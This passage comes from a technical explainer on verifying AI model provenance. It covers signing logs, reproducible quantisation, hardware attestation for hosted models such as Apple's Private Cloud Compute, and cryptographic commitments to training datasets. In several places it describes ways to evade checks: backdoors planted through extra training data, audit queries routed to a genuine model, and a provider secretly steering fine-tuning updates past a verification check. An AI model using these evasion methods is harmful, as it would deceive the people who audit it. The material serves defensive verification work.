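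The software is also still changing. Sigstore's *Releases* page for model-signing listed 1.1.1 as the latest version in May 2026. Version 1.0 had a serious bug that could make the command-line tool also report that a failed check had passed. An automated system that relied on this result would then have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced the second version of Rekor in October 2025 and promised to switch all users to it gradually. Sigstore now plans to keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 and the coming move to signatures that can withstand quantum computers both require changes to signing software, so Sigstore hopes to disrupt users only once.

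The delay matters because version 2 is much easier to monitor and has built-in support for witnesses. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why one NVIDIA software project, AICR, switched early. The project's developers wanted to watch for entries that someone else had made under its identity. Version 1 had no suitable search, and the log grew about 50 times faster than its entries could be read. Version 2 lets a reader fetch entries in blocks of 256, so a single program can keep up.

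### What CoSAI and the IETF propose

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose participants include Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Anthropic. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends the OpenSSF format. It also advises publishers to sign a checkpoint as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and release. A second signature at release is also worthwhile. The paper advises users to check the model as late as possible, ideally just before loading it into memory.

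CoSAI sorts organisations into three levels of maturity:

- At level 1, a signature ties the model's files to the identity of whoever made them.
- At level 2, signatures also link the model to the models and other components it came from.
- At level 3, signed statements describe how the publisher made the model and what properties it has, such as a test score, and software uses them to decide automatically whether the model may run.

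An organisation could reach level 3 without a public log, because all three levels depend on signatures. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting a publisher who turns out to have made a false claim. A log would help by preventing the publisher from denying or quietly replacing the claim.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a log-centred design called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes it for supply chains of every kind. The maker of a product signs a statement about it, for example that a checkpoint has a certain hash, and sends the statement to a log operator. The operator checks the statement against the log's admission rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt containing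 a signed proof that the statement is there. The maker passes on the statement and receipt together, so customers can check both without contacting the log.

SCITT resembles Sigstore, but Sigstore is a working service with its own certificate authority, public log and software, while SCITT is a specification. Any organisation can implement SCITT, set its own admission rules and choose whose identities to accept. SCITT also requires signatures in the COSE format, while Sigstore is more flexible about formats.

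When Meiklejohn and colleagues chose Sigstore, SCITT was at an early stage and its developers described it as unsuitable for production. That objection is now weaker because the IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, which is the first of two levels on its standards track. A companion document on how software should communicate with a SCITT log has IETF approval but is still with the editors, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page.

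### Models made from other models

Many people run a modified copy of a model instead of the file that the original publisher signed. Someone may have converted the model to another file format, quantised it by storing each weight in fewer bits (often 4 instead of 16) so that it fits on a smaller computer, or fine-tuned it by training it further on their own data. Each of these changes gives the file a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. Comparing hashes therefore can't distinguish a faithful 4-bit copy from a sabotaged one, because neither matches the original.

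If the person who quantised the model signs the result, users learn who made it but not whether it is a faithful copy. The direct way to find out is to repeat the process and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the process as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantised file and T is the quantising program. W stands for the original weights, θ for the recipe (how many bits each part of the model gets), C for calibration data that indicates which weights matter most, and M for other parts such as the tokenizer. E is the environment, meaning the version of the program, how it was compiled and the type of processor.

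They looked at the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. Two contained no model weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the process, partly because GGUF has no field for the environment. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. They matched one using only the information the publisher had disclosed, and seven on an ordinary PC processor after adding the exact recipe and one compiler setting. The setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Small rounding differences make the program choose different scales for some blocks of weights, so two honest people can produce different files from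 the same model. Turning the setting off made the results agree across the two types of computer in their main comparison, with no measurable loss of quality, but off was still not the default in September 2026.

If a comparison allows small differences, an attacker could hide changes within them. Liu and Tsai showed this by slightly changing the numbers that represent a single word in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and all three of their statistical tests missed the change. An exact comparison would detect even one altered bit.

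They propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest containing the hash of the original weights and all the other inputs. Independent parties would repeat the process and post to a transparency log whether their result matched. Users could rely on those reports without doing the work themselves, and nobody could remove a report of a mismatch unnoticed. This would verify only the quantising. If the original model contained a backdoor, or if its maker had designed it to misbehave only once quantised, an honest rebuild would reproduce the problem.

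Fine-tuning is harder to repeat, because outsiders rarely have the training data. The fine-tuner can instead sign a statement giving the hashes of the new model and its parent, as in CoSAI's level 2. If someone later found a backdoor in the parent, investigators could look for every model whose maker had named it as the parent. Under Rekor version 2, they would have to collect the statements from hubs, because the log does not store them. They would also have to rely on the fine-tuner, who could name the wrong parent or none.

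Researchers are developing statistical tests for such cases. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares the weights of two models for patterns that survive further training. Independently trained models can share some of these patterns, so the test has to separate those common to many models from those specific to one checkpoint. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) needs only the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts, but it assumes that the investigator has a list that includes every task used in the fine-tuning. Such tests can provide evidence against a false claim about a model's parent, or suggest a parent where the log has no link. Their results are probabilities, whereas a matching hash gives near certainty.

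## Can users of a hosted model check that it is the logged one?

People who use a model through an app or an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to a provider's servers) never receive its weights, so they cannot hash them and compare the result with the log. Even if the log entry is accurate, they need separate evidence that the provider is running the logged checkpoint. The best evidence so far comes from the server's own hardware, but it identifies the software running there more clearly than the model.

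A provider might substitute a smaller or quantised model because it is cheaper to run, or send requests to whichever version has spare capacity when it is busy. Some users go through resellers. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the answers of hosted models, cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services that claimed to be compatible with official ones. These services had been used in 187 research papers.

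### Testing a model from outside

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tried to detect model substitution from text alone. They trained classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 samples from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time.

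Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In tests, models gave their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or quantisation were right, and a hidden instruction could often make one model give another's name. A dishonest provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are more informative, but in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock, did not return them.

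An auditor who had the right weights could rerun a request and compare the answers. But hosted models are often nondeterministic, meaning the same weights and question can produce different answers. One cause is that models usually pick each word partly at random. An auditor could reproduce those choices if the provider recorded the random numbers.

Rounding is harder to reproduce. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) equals 0. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

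An honest provider can therefore fail an exact comparison, while a looser one can let an attacker hide changes, as Liu and Tsai showed for quantised files. Engineers can make the arithmetic repeatable, but this usually makes it slower. Even then, a match would show at most that the right model produced that one answer. The provider could still use a cheaper model for requests that don't look like audits.

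*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) tries to close this gap by having the provider commit to a record of the model's internal activity while it produces an answer. A commitment is a published value that fixes the record without revealing it. The provider has to publish it when answering, before an auditor asks to see the record. The commitments took 224 bytes per request and added at most 2.1% overhead when the server handled 32 requests at once.

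### How a server can identify its software

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement of which software it is running. This signed statement is an attestation. Together with a public log, it lets a user's device check the server before sending anything:

1. The provider hashes each new version of its server software and logs the hash.
2. When a server starts, its hardware hashes the software that it loads.
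3. The hardware signs an attestation containing this hash and a public key. The matching private key never leaves the server.
4. The user's device checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor and that the hash is in the log.
5. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

A provider that wanted to run altered software would have to record it in the log, where researchers could find it, because users' devices would refuse to connect to unlogged software.

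### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The main deployed example is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the log covers all code that runs on the servers. Apple promises to publish the binaries (the compiled programs) within 90 days of the log entry, or earlier if the related software updates come out first. Devices check only that a release is in the log, so new software could handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

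The design also makes it hard to direct a particular user's requests to a tampered server. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address, and they carry a credential that doesn't identify the user.

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a Mac that has Apple silicon and 16 GB of memory can check the log's consistency, download the binaries for each release and run them on a virtual server with "demonstration models". They can also modify the software to study how it works. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that the researcher Drinor Selmanaj received $150,000 for a flaw that exposed data linked to AI requests.

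In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. The original servers use Apple chips, while the new ones combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation now relies on at least two independent vendors, so breaking one vendor's protection should not be enough.

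Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. An ordinary attestation shows that a processor is genuine but not who has it, and an attacker who has a genuine machine could physically tamper with it. A ledger makes it possible to reject machines that don't belong to the service. In its announcement, Apple didn't specify who can read the ledger. It described the protections as "gradually ramping" up during a summer preview, so the earliest requests on the new servers did not have all of them.

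### Does the log cover the weights?

In its announcements, Apple promises a log of code and describes model files as having the same protection against tampering as code, but it doesn't state that the log includes hashes of the weights. Apple's PCC Security Guide has a chapter on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage how a server behaves while it is running, according to a contents list recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. Some of what shapes an answer may therefore be separate from the main software.

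A software log could still commit the operator to particular weights indirectly. If the logged program contained a hash of the weights and loaded only weights that matched it, changing the model would require a new log entry. Researchers could look for such a check in the binaries. Apple's announcements establish that a device can verify the software that handles its request, but not that it can verify which model answers.

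In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the PCC model from December 2025 to early March 2026, and a new model was announced partway through. To check whether the model had changed, they repeated some of their earlier requests, got the same results, and concluded that it had not. A public hash of the weights would have let them look this up instead.

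### Can outsiders check the software?

PCC doesn't have reproducible builds, which would let anyone turn the source code into the same binary, bit for bit. flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* argues that nobody outside Apple can therefore confirm that the servers run the published source code.

Apple's documents support the criticism. Apple promises binaries for every production release but source code for only some of the security-critical parts. Google Cloud describes the host software on its PCC servers as open source, but that software is just one layer. Outsiders would still have to rebuild it and get the same hash.

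Outsiders can still tell which binary is running, because its hash is in the log and they can download the binary. To learn what it does, they have to study machine code, which takes much longer than reading source code. Dittmar and colleagues add that the binaries lack symbols, the names that help a reader work out what each part does.

They also found a case where the source code would have misled a reader. In the published code, the server checks the signature on a token showing that the user is allowed to use PCC. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the server accepted the token anyway, so the check seemed to be turned off. (An attacker would still have needed a second, valid token.)

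Even if anyone could rebuild the software, an attestation still wouldn't show what a program does, just as a hash doesn't show how a model behaves. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of PCC with two logged photo-processing programs. Both passed the same checks and returned identical images for 27 photographs, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could reconstruct its 64 × 64 pixel input almost perfectly.

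Husain and Nguyen's experiment shows that the automatic check on a user's device can't replace the work of the researchers who are supposed to read the logged binaries. The experiment didn't include those researchers, who might have found the extra code. Husain and Nguyen also didn't test Apple's servers, and they don't suggest that Apple keeps users' photos.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta uses a similar design for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone compares the server's attestation with a third party's ledger before it sends a request. The internet company Cloudflare currently operates the ledger, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

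The security firm NCC Group assessed the service for Meta. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) lists server images and "hashes of LLM prompts", but not weights, as examples of what Cloudflare logs. The prompts are presumably Meta's instructions to the model, not users' messages. Logging them is useful because changing an instruction can alter a model's answers as much as changing the software can.

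Trail of Bits, another security firm, audited the system in 2025 and rated several findings "High" severity. Outsiders could not reproduce the server images, which made independent review harder. The attestation was also not tied to Meta's own machines, a weakness that a hardware ledger like Apple's could address. These findings don't automatically apply to Apple. The attestation findings concern AMD processors and Apple's new servers use Intel ones, although flyingpenguin describes the two services as using the same hardware stack.

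Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, with less public evidence. It cited an outside auditor's review of the design and promised further attestation. Users had to trust the auditor, whereas a log lets other people repeat at least part of the check.

### Proposals for closed models

Developers who keep their weights secret could still publish a hash of them. One proposal is to put this hash in the model's public identifier. At present, a developer can change the model behind a name without telling anyone. If the identifier included the hash, a developer who changed the model would have to change the identifier or give a false one.

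The hash would need to cover more than the weights, because the tokenizer and the provider's system prompt also affect the model's answers. A provider that ran several quantised versions would need an identifier for each.

A server can report the logged model's hash while running a different model, so the hash alone doesn't prove which model is running. The signed receipts that AEX proposes would preserve the server's claim as evidence, because they tie each request to its answer, but they would not show which weights produced the answer. An attestation could show this if the server's software hashed the weights as it loaded them and the hardware signed the result.

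A provider could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed weights produced a particular answer, without revealing anything else. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces* puts the overhead of proofs of this kind at 1,000 to 10,000 times, which is far too much for everyday use.

Escrow would postpone the check. The developer would give a copy of the weights to a third party, which would release them on an agreed date or once public models were at least as capable in the areas of concern. Anyone could then hash the file, compare the hash with the log and rerun the original safety tests. Knowing that the weights would be released might discourage a developer from lying, but the extra copy could be stolen, and an error might stay hidden for years. Nondeterminism would also make it hard to show that the released weights had produced a particular old answer.

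A developer can also prove that it still has a file without giving anyone a copy. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Outsiders can't check such a promise directly, but a method called proof of retrievability would let them test it:

1. The developer cuts the archived file into blocks, computes a short tag for each block and logs a commitment to the file.
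2. At regular intervals, a public source of random numbers selects some of the blocks.
3. The developer uses the selected blocks and their tags to compute a short proof.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the log. With a suitable zero-knowledge version, they learn nothing about the weights.

The selection must be unpredictable, or the developer could keep only the blocks it expected to need. If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, the chance that k random selections all miss the gap is about (1 − f)ᵏ. With 1% of the file missing, 460 selections reveal the loss about 99% of the time. A single missing block would probably escape notice, so designers add redundant data that lets the owner fill small gaps. Keeping a few terabytes in the cloud costs at most some hundreds of dollars a year, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

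A developer could log the hash of a file full of zeros and prove every month that it still had the file. It could also register a weaker model than the one it sells. None of these proposals can work until an auditor confirms that the logged hash comes from the model users are served. The auditor would need access to the servers that handle users' requests, and would have to hash the weights loaded there and log a signed statement of the result.

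The best time for an auditor to inspect the provider's servers is when the model is released, because the developer's internal records may later be the only link between an archived file and the model people used. One visit would not rule out a later swap, so the auditor would have to return unannounced or rely on attestations that include the weights. The auditor, rather than the provider, would also have to choose which servers to inspect, since the provider could keep the logged model on a few machines just to pass the inspection.

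## How can a training dataset be logged without publishing it?

A developer can keep a dataset private and log a single hash that commits it to every record. The developer can later prove that a particular record is or isn't in the dataset without revealing any of the others. The cryptography is fast, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same record, because changing a single character changes the hash.

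### One hash for the whole dataset

The simplest design uses a Merkle tree like the one inside a log, with a leaf for each record. The developer enters only the root in the public log and keeps the rest of the tree on its own computers.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, applied this design to about 9,600 recordings of traffic in Melbourne, each labelled with a type of vehicle:

leaf = H(ID ‖ label ‖ hash of the recording ‖ hash of the features)

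The features are the processed audio that the model trains on. If the dataset had only eight records, numbered 0 to 7, changing the label of record 5 from "truck" to "car" would change leaf 5, node 4–5, node 4–7 and the root. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data, and stops if the result differs from the logged root.

Even a few wrong labels can harm a model. When Dahme relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, the resulting models classified 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings.

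To prove that record 5 is in the dataset, the developer shows the record with an ordinary inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes of leaf 4, node 6–7 and node 0–3. The person asking sees no other records.

### Guessing what is behind a hash

One of those three hashes, leaf 4, comes from somebody else's record. Although SHA-256 can't be run backwards, anyone can hash guesses until one matches. If record 4 is a ten-digit phone number, there are ten billion possibilities, and a computer that tries a billion a second will get through them in ten seconds. Figures in *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020) imply that a single gaming graphics card could already compute about 5.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second.

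The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has warned for years that hashing data does not make it anonymous. In 2012 its chief technologist, Ed Felten, pointed out that a laptop could hash all one billion possible Social Security numbers during a coffee break. The FTC later accused the counselling service BetterHelp of sending its users' hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would identify the users.

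Using plain hashes as leaves hides long documents that nobody else has. But anyone with a copy of a document can hash it and check whether it matches a leaf, and anyone can discover short or predictable records by hashing guesses. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses plain hashes and describes this as committing to a dataset "without revealing individual documents", which isn't true of documents that others have or can guess.

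The risk comes from individual leaves, which appear in proofs or in a published list. A node above two unknown phone numbers is much safer, because trying all 10²⁰ possible pairs at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years.

The remedy is a salt, a random number that the developer adds to each record before hashing it:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ record)

Anyone trying to guess a record now has to guess its salt too. With 256-bit salts, a million of those graphics cards would need about 6 × 10⁵³ years to try every value. To prove that record 5 is present, the developer reveals its salt and keeps the other salts secret. Each record needs its own salt because a shared one would become public with the first proof.

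Someone other than the developer can hold the salts. *CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for clinical studies in which each patient has a secret salt. Patients can use the salt to show which record is theirs and to get a receipt proving that a particular analysis included or excluded that record.

### Proving that a record is absent

With an ordinary Merkle tree, a developer can prove that a record is missing only by opening every leaf, because the record could be under any of them.

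Sorting the records lets a developer prove that a record is not in the dataset. Suppose a dataset of words is in alphabetical order and someone asks about "finch". The developer shows that "eagle" is at position 3 and "goose" is at position 4, which leaves no room for "finch" between them. But the person asking has learned two words they didn't ask about. Sorting by hash would show them two hashes instead, but they could try to guess the words behind those hashes, and with enough questions they could collect every hash in the dataset.

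A dishonest developer could also put "finch" out of order, at position 7. It could then prove that the word was present by showing leaf 7, or absent by showing leaves 3 and 4.

To prevent this, a record's hash can determine its place. A sparse Merkle tree, the structure that Shahid and colleagues build on, has a place for every possible hash, and almost all the places are empty. The developer proves that a record is absent by showing that its place is empty.

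Meiklejohn and colleagues use a more compact tree that leaves out the empty branches. Suppose positions are four bits long and only 0010, 0111 and 1100 are occupied. The two positions that start with 0 meet at one node. To show that 0101 is empty, the developer reveals this node and its two branches, which lead only to 0010 and 0111. This proof still reveals the positions of two neighbouring records, so anyone who can calculate a record's position can test guesses about what those records are.

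### Hiding the neighbours

Meiklejohn and colleagues hide the neighbours by putting a salted hash at each leaf and calculating the leaf's position with a verifiable random function (VRF). Only the holder of a secret key can compute the VRF, but anyone with the matching public key can check a result. The outputs look random, so a neighbour's position no longer helps a guesser.

The developer picks a secret key k and publishes gᵏ. Here g is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover k from gᵏ. For a record D, the output is

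y = H₁(D)ᵏ

where H₁ is a hash function that produces elements of the group. Hashing y gives the record's position. To prove that y is correct without revealing k, the developer picks a random number r and computes

s = H₂(D, gʳ, H₁(D)ʳ)

t = r − ks

where H₂ is another hash function. The developer sends y, s and t. The person asking then checks that

s = H₂(D, gᵗ · (gᵏ)ˢ, H₁(D)ᵗ · yˢ)

This works because t + ks = r, so the last two inputs again equal gʳ and H₁(D)ʳ. The check would fail if the developer had used a different key for this record to send the asker to an empty place.

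The result is a zero-knowledge set, a commitment to a set that lets its owner prove whether something is in it while revealing almost nothing else. (The length of a proof still gives a rough idea of how many records there are.) It has three operations:

1. **Commit.** The developer generates the keys, computes a position for every record, places the salted hashes there and builds the tree. It publishes the root and the public key, and keeps the secret key, records and salts.
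2. **Query.** Someone asks about a document. The developer computes its position and the VRF proof. If the document is in the set, the developer answers 1 and adds an inclusion proof. Otherwise it answers 0 and adds a non-inclusion proof.
3. **Verify.** The person asking checks the position against the public key. They then check the inclusion proof if the answer was 1, or the non-inclusion proof if it was 0.

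Meiklejohn and colleagues' printed verify algorithm appears to swap the two branches of its last step, so it checks for inclusion when the answer is 0. Software that copied the algorithm literally would reject honest answers.

In their benchmark, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. They ran out of memory beyond that size but expect that storing the tree on disk would allow billions of entries. The code they used comes from Parakeet, a system developed for WhatsApp.

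The privacy of a zero-knowledge set makes outsiders more dependent on the developer. To check whether a document is in the dataset, they have to show it to the developer, which can refuse to answer. Plain hashes let anyone who has the document and a list of the leaves check without the developer's help.

A truthful answer can also reveal more than the question asked. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge sets for lists of software components, so that customers can ask about a vulnerable component without seeing the whole list. If one component always requires two others, a "yes" for that component reveals all three. The paper estimates that a "no" reveals fewer than two further components on average. Similarly, a "yes" for one chapter of a book would suggest that a training dataset also contained the other chapters.

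Sorger and colleagues put each commitment in a transparency log and allow only one per product. Otherwise, a supplier could commit to an honest list for regulators and a cleaner one for customers. Each version of a dataset also needs to be limited to one commitment, and anyone reading the log could spot a second one.

### Finding which part changed

A root that doesn't match shows that something changed, but not what. A company that has already trained a model on an altered dataset would want to know how many labels were wrong.

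A Merkle tree built around a file's structure can show which part of the file was changed. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) gives every cell of a table its own leaf. If row 3 of the column "amount" contains 42, the leaf is a hash of "col:amount:3:42". The cells in each column form one tree, and the roots of the column trees form another. For a model checkpoint in the common safetensors format, each leaf covers one tensor (a named block of weights), including its name, shape and number format.

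They changed one cell or byte at a time, in eight trials per file, and compared their trees with conventional ones that had a leaf for each row or megabyte.

| File | Places left to search, conventional tree | Places left to search, new tree | Time to build, compared with conventional tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 3 columns | 3 cells | 1 cell | 4.1 times |
| Table with 30 columns | 30 cells | 1 cell | 29.7 times |
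| Model with 5 tensors | 5 tensors | 1 tensor | 3.3 times |
| Model with 80 tensors | 40.5 tensors on average | 1 tensor | 5.7 times |

The new trees identified the right cell or tensor every time. Every cell and tensor has its own leaf, so Ali and Cassioli expected 100% accuracy, and the trials mainly show that the software works. All the files were under 2 MB and took less than a second to hash. Nobody has yet tried the method on a dataset or model of realistic size. Each leaf includes its row number, so inserting a row changes the leaves for all later rows. In a 20-row table, one new row made the software report changes in 12 to 16 rows, depending on the column.

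The method also makes it harder to keep a dataset private, because to find a change, users must compare their file with an authentic copy. The prototype can get this copy from a public file-sharing network. The developer of a private dataset could send only the leaf hashes, but anyone who received them could learn whether a cell contains "spam" or "not spam" by hashing both values. To prevent this, the developer would have to salt every cell before hashing it or make the comparison itself.

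### What counts as a record?

Meiklejohn and colleagues let a record be anything from a single data point to an entire dataset. Whatever the developer chooses, a query works only if both sides hash exactly the same data. If the developer's copy of an article has curly apostrophes and the publisher's has straight ones, the hashes differ, and the developer can correctly prove that the publisher's version is absent.

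Developers strip menus, adverts and code from web pages before training, so a publisher's copy of a page is likely to differ from the version in the dataset. A developer could publish its cleaning program and log the program's hash, so that publishers could prepare their own copies in the same way.

Extra information in the leaf can also prevent a match. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each example together with its label, source, licence and a hash describing how it was processed. These details are useful evidence, but a publisher who has only the text can't reproduce the leaf. An absence proof would show only that one combination of text, source and licence is missing, and the same text might be in the dataset under another combination. The developer could avoid this by using only the text to set the leaf's position and storing the other details at the leaf.

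A commitment can also cover too little. Xu and colleagues' record of a training run uses a tree of document IDs. Unless each ID depends on the document's contents, someone could rewrite a document without changing the tree's root.

**Near-duplicates.** Web pages often differ from one another only by small edits, formatting or copied passages. Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FOLD*, found that 40.66% of a 30-million-document sample from Common Crawl were near-duplicates of other documents. Developers usually remove these before training, often with a method called MinHash:

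1. Split each document into overlapping runs of three to five words.
2. Apply many different hash functions to every run. Bore and colleagues use 112.
3. For each function, keep only the smallest result.
4. Compare two documents by counting how many of their 112 values agree.

The share of values that agree estimates the documents' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs found in both documents divided by the number found in either. Bore and colleagues treat documents that score at least 0.7 as near-duplicates. To save time, software compares only documents that share a group of values. On three million documents, one widely used system took two hours to find 92% of the near-duplicates that comparing every pair found in five days.

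Removing near-duplicates can make an absence proof misleading. If a dataset already contains a republished copy of an article, the deduplication software discards the original, and the developer can then prove that the original is absent. The developer could also commit to the MinHash values and answer questions about similar text, but it would have to choose a similarity cut-off.

Committing to short passages instead of whole documents would help to find partial copies. Bore and colleagues' Common Crawl sample contains 28.66 billion runs of five words. Committing to all of them would take nearly eight hours at the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, compared with half a minute for the sample's 30 million documents. But many five-word runs are common phrases, so finding one would prove little. Short records would also let an outsider extract the data. Someone who knew four words of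 a document could ask about every possible fifth word, then repeat this one word further along. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit the number of questions.

Language models are trained on tokens rather than raw text. If the developer hashes the tokens, outsiders need the same tokenizer to check whether a text is in the dataset. Developers also often join documents and cut the result into equal lengths, so a record might begin halfway through an article. Hashing the cleaned text before tokenizing and cutting it makes checking easier, but the commitment then covers something slightly different from what the model is trained on.

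Meiklejohn and colleagues' design assumes that the developer fixes the dataset in advance, but many datasets keep growing. The developer would have to commit to each new version, and a proof that an article is missing from the March version would not show that it is missing from April's.

### A newspaper looks for its article

Suppose a newspaper suspects that a developer's dataset contains one of its articles. The developer has logged the dataset's version and root, the VRF public key, and the hash of the cleaning program.

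The newspaper runs its web page through the program and sends the cleaned text to the developer, which answers 0 with a non-inclusion proof. The newspaper checks the VRF proof and the non-inclusion proof, and confirms that the root matches the one in the log. It then knows, without trusting the developer's word, that no record in this version consists of exactly that text.

This is better evidence than a failed search for traces of the article in the model's output, because failing to detect a text does not show that the developer left it out (*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, 2026).

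The newspaper then tries a copy that another website republished with a new first paragraph. This time the answer is 1, and the inclusion proof is valid. If the developer also opens the information stored at the leaf, the newspaper learns which site the copy came from.

The second answer is more conclusive than the first because it shows that the dataset contained that copy of the article, and the developer can't retract that answer. If the answer had been 0 again, the dataset might still have contained a third version. Neither answer establishes whether the developer needed a licence, which is a question for a court. The answers also don't show that the developer trained its model on the committed data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) tries to show this by tying the answers to the training run.

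The newspaper might still find that the model can recite the article, but this would not show that the absence proof was wrong. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them. Some of these had near-duplicates in the data or overlapped with shorter passages, while others were predictable, such as sequences of numbers. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches cut the figure to about 1%.

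Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on overlapping fragments of a chosen text, and the models learned to reproduce it even though no long stretch of it appeared in the training data. A developer could therefore train on an article in pieces and still correctly prove that the full article was absent from the dataset.

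## Does a logged dataset prove what a model was trained on?

A logged dataset does not prove what a model was trained on. A publisher can log one dataset and train on another, or train on the logged dataset plus a few hundred extra documents, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. The dataset and checkpoint would each still match their logged hashes, but matching hashes don't show that the dataset produced the checkpoint.

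More detailed logs don't by themselves prove what a model was trained on. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes software that records when a training program uses each example, puts the records in a Merkle tree and posts the root to a blockchain. After that, nobody can alter a record without the change being detectable. But the developer runs the software and could leave out some examples before posting the root.

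Outsiders need evidence about the training itself. They could rerun parts of it, use a tamper-resistant program that records every step, ask for a cryptographic proof, or rely on protected hardware.

### Rerunning parts of the training

Training is a long series of small updates. At each step, the program takes the current weights θ, the optimizer state s (running averages that the training algorithm keeps) and a batch of data d, and computes

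(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ)

Two training runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random weights, so a verifier can't train a second model and compare the two. But anyone who has the weights and optimizer state from the start of a short stretch of training, and the batches used in it, can repeat that stretch and get almost the same result.

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues described a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results with the saved ones. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that other researchers later found ways to forge such records with fewer resources than honest training requires.

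Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud tried an approach in 2023 that needs less computation, called proof-of-training-data. A model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can test whether each saved checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer declared. But a model that also trained on undeclared data would still show the effect for the declared data. *Training Witnesses* reports that the method can't reliably detect such additions.

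In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested versions of both methods. In their scenario, a company pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, and the provider secretly nudges each update towards a wrong answer, as strongly as the check allows. Without any check, the provider changed 86% of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and the figure was the same with the memorisation test. A proof-of-learning check stopped the attack when it compared the weights after every step, but every attack succeeded when the check compared them only every 2,000 steps to save storage.

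OVIG, their own system, works as follows:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, the dataset and all the settings, including the order of the batches.
2. The provider trains the model, saves its state every 2,000 steps, and posts a Merkle root of the saved states.
3. A random number that nobody could have known earlier selects some of the stretches.
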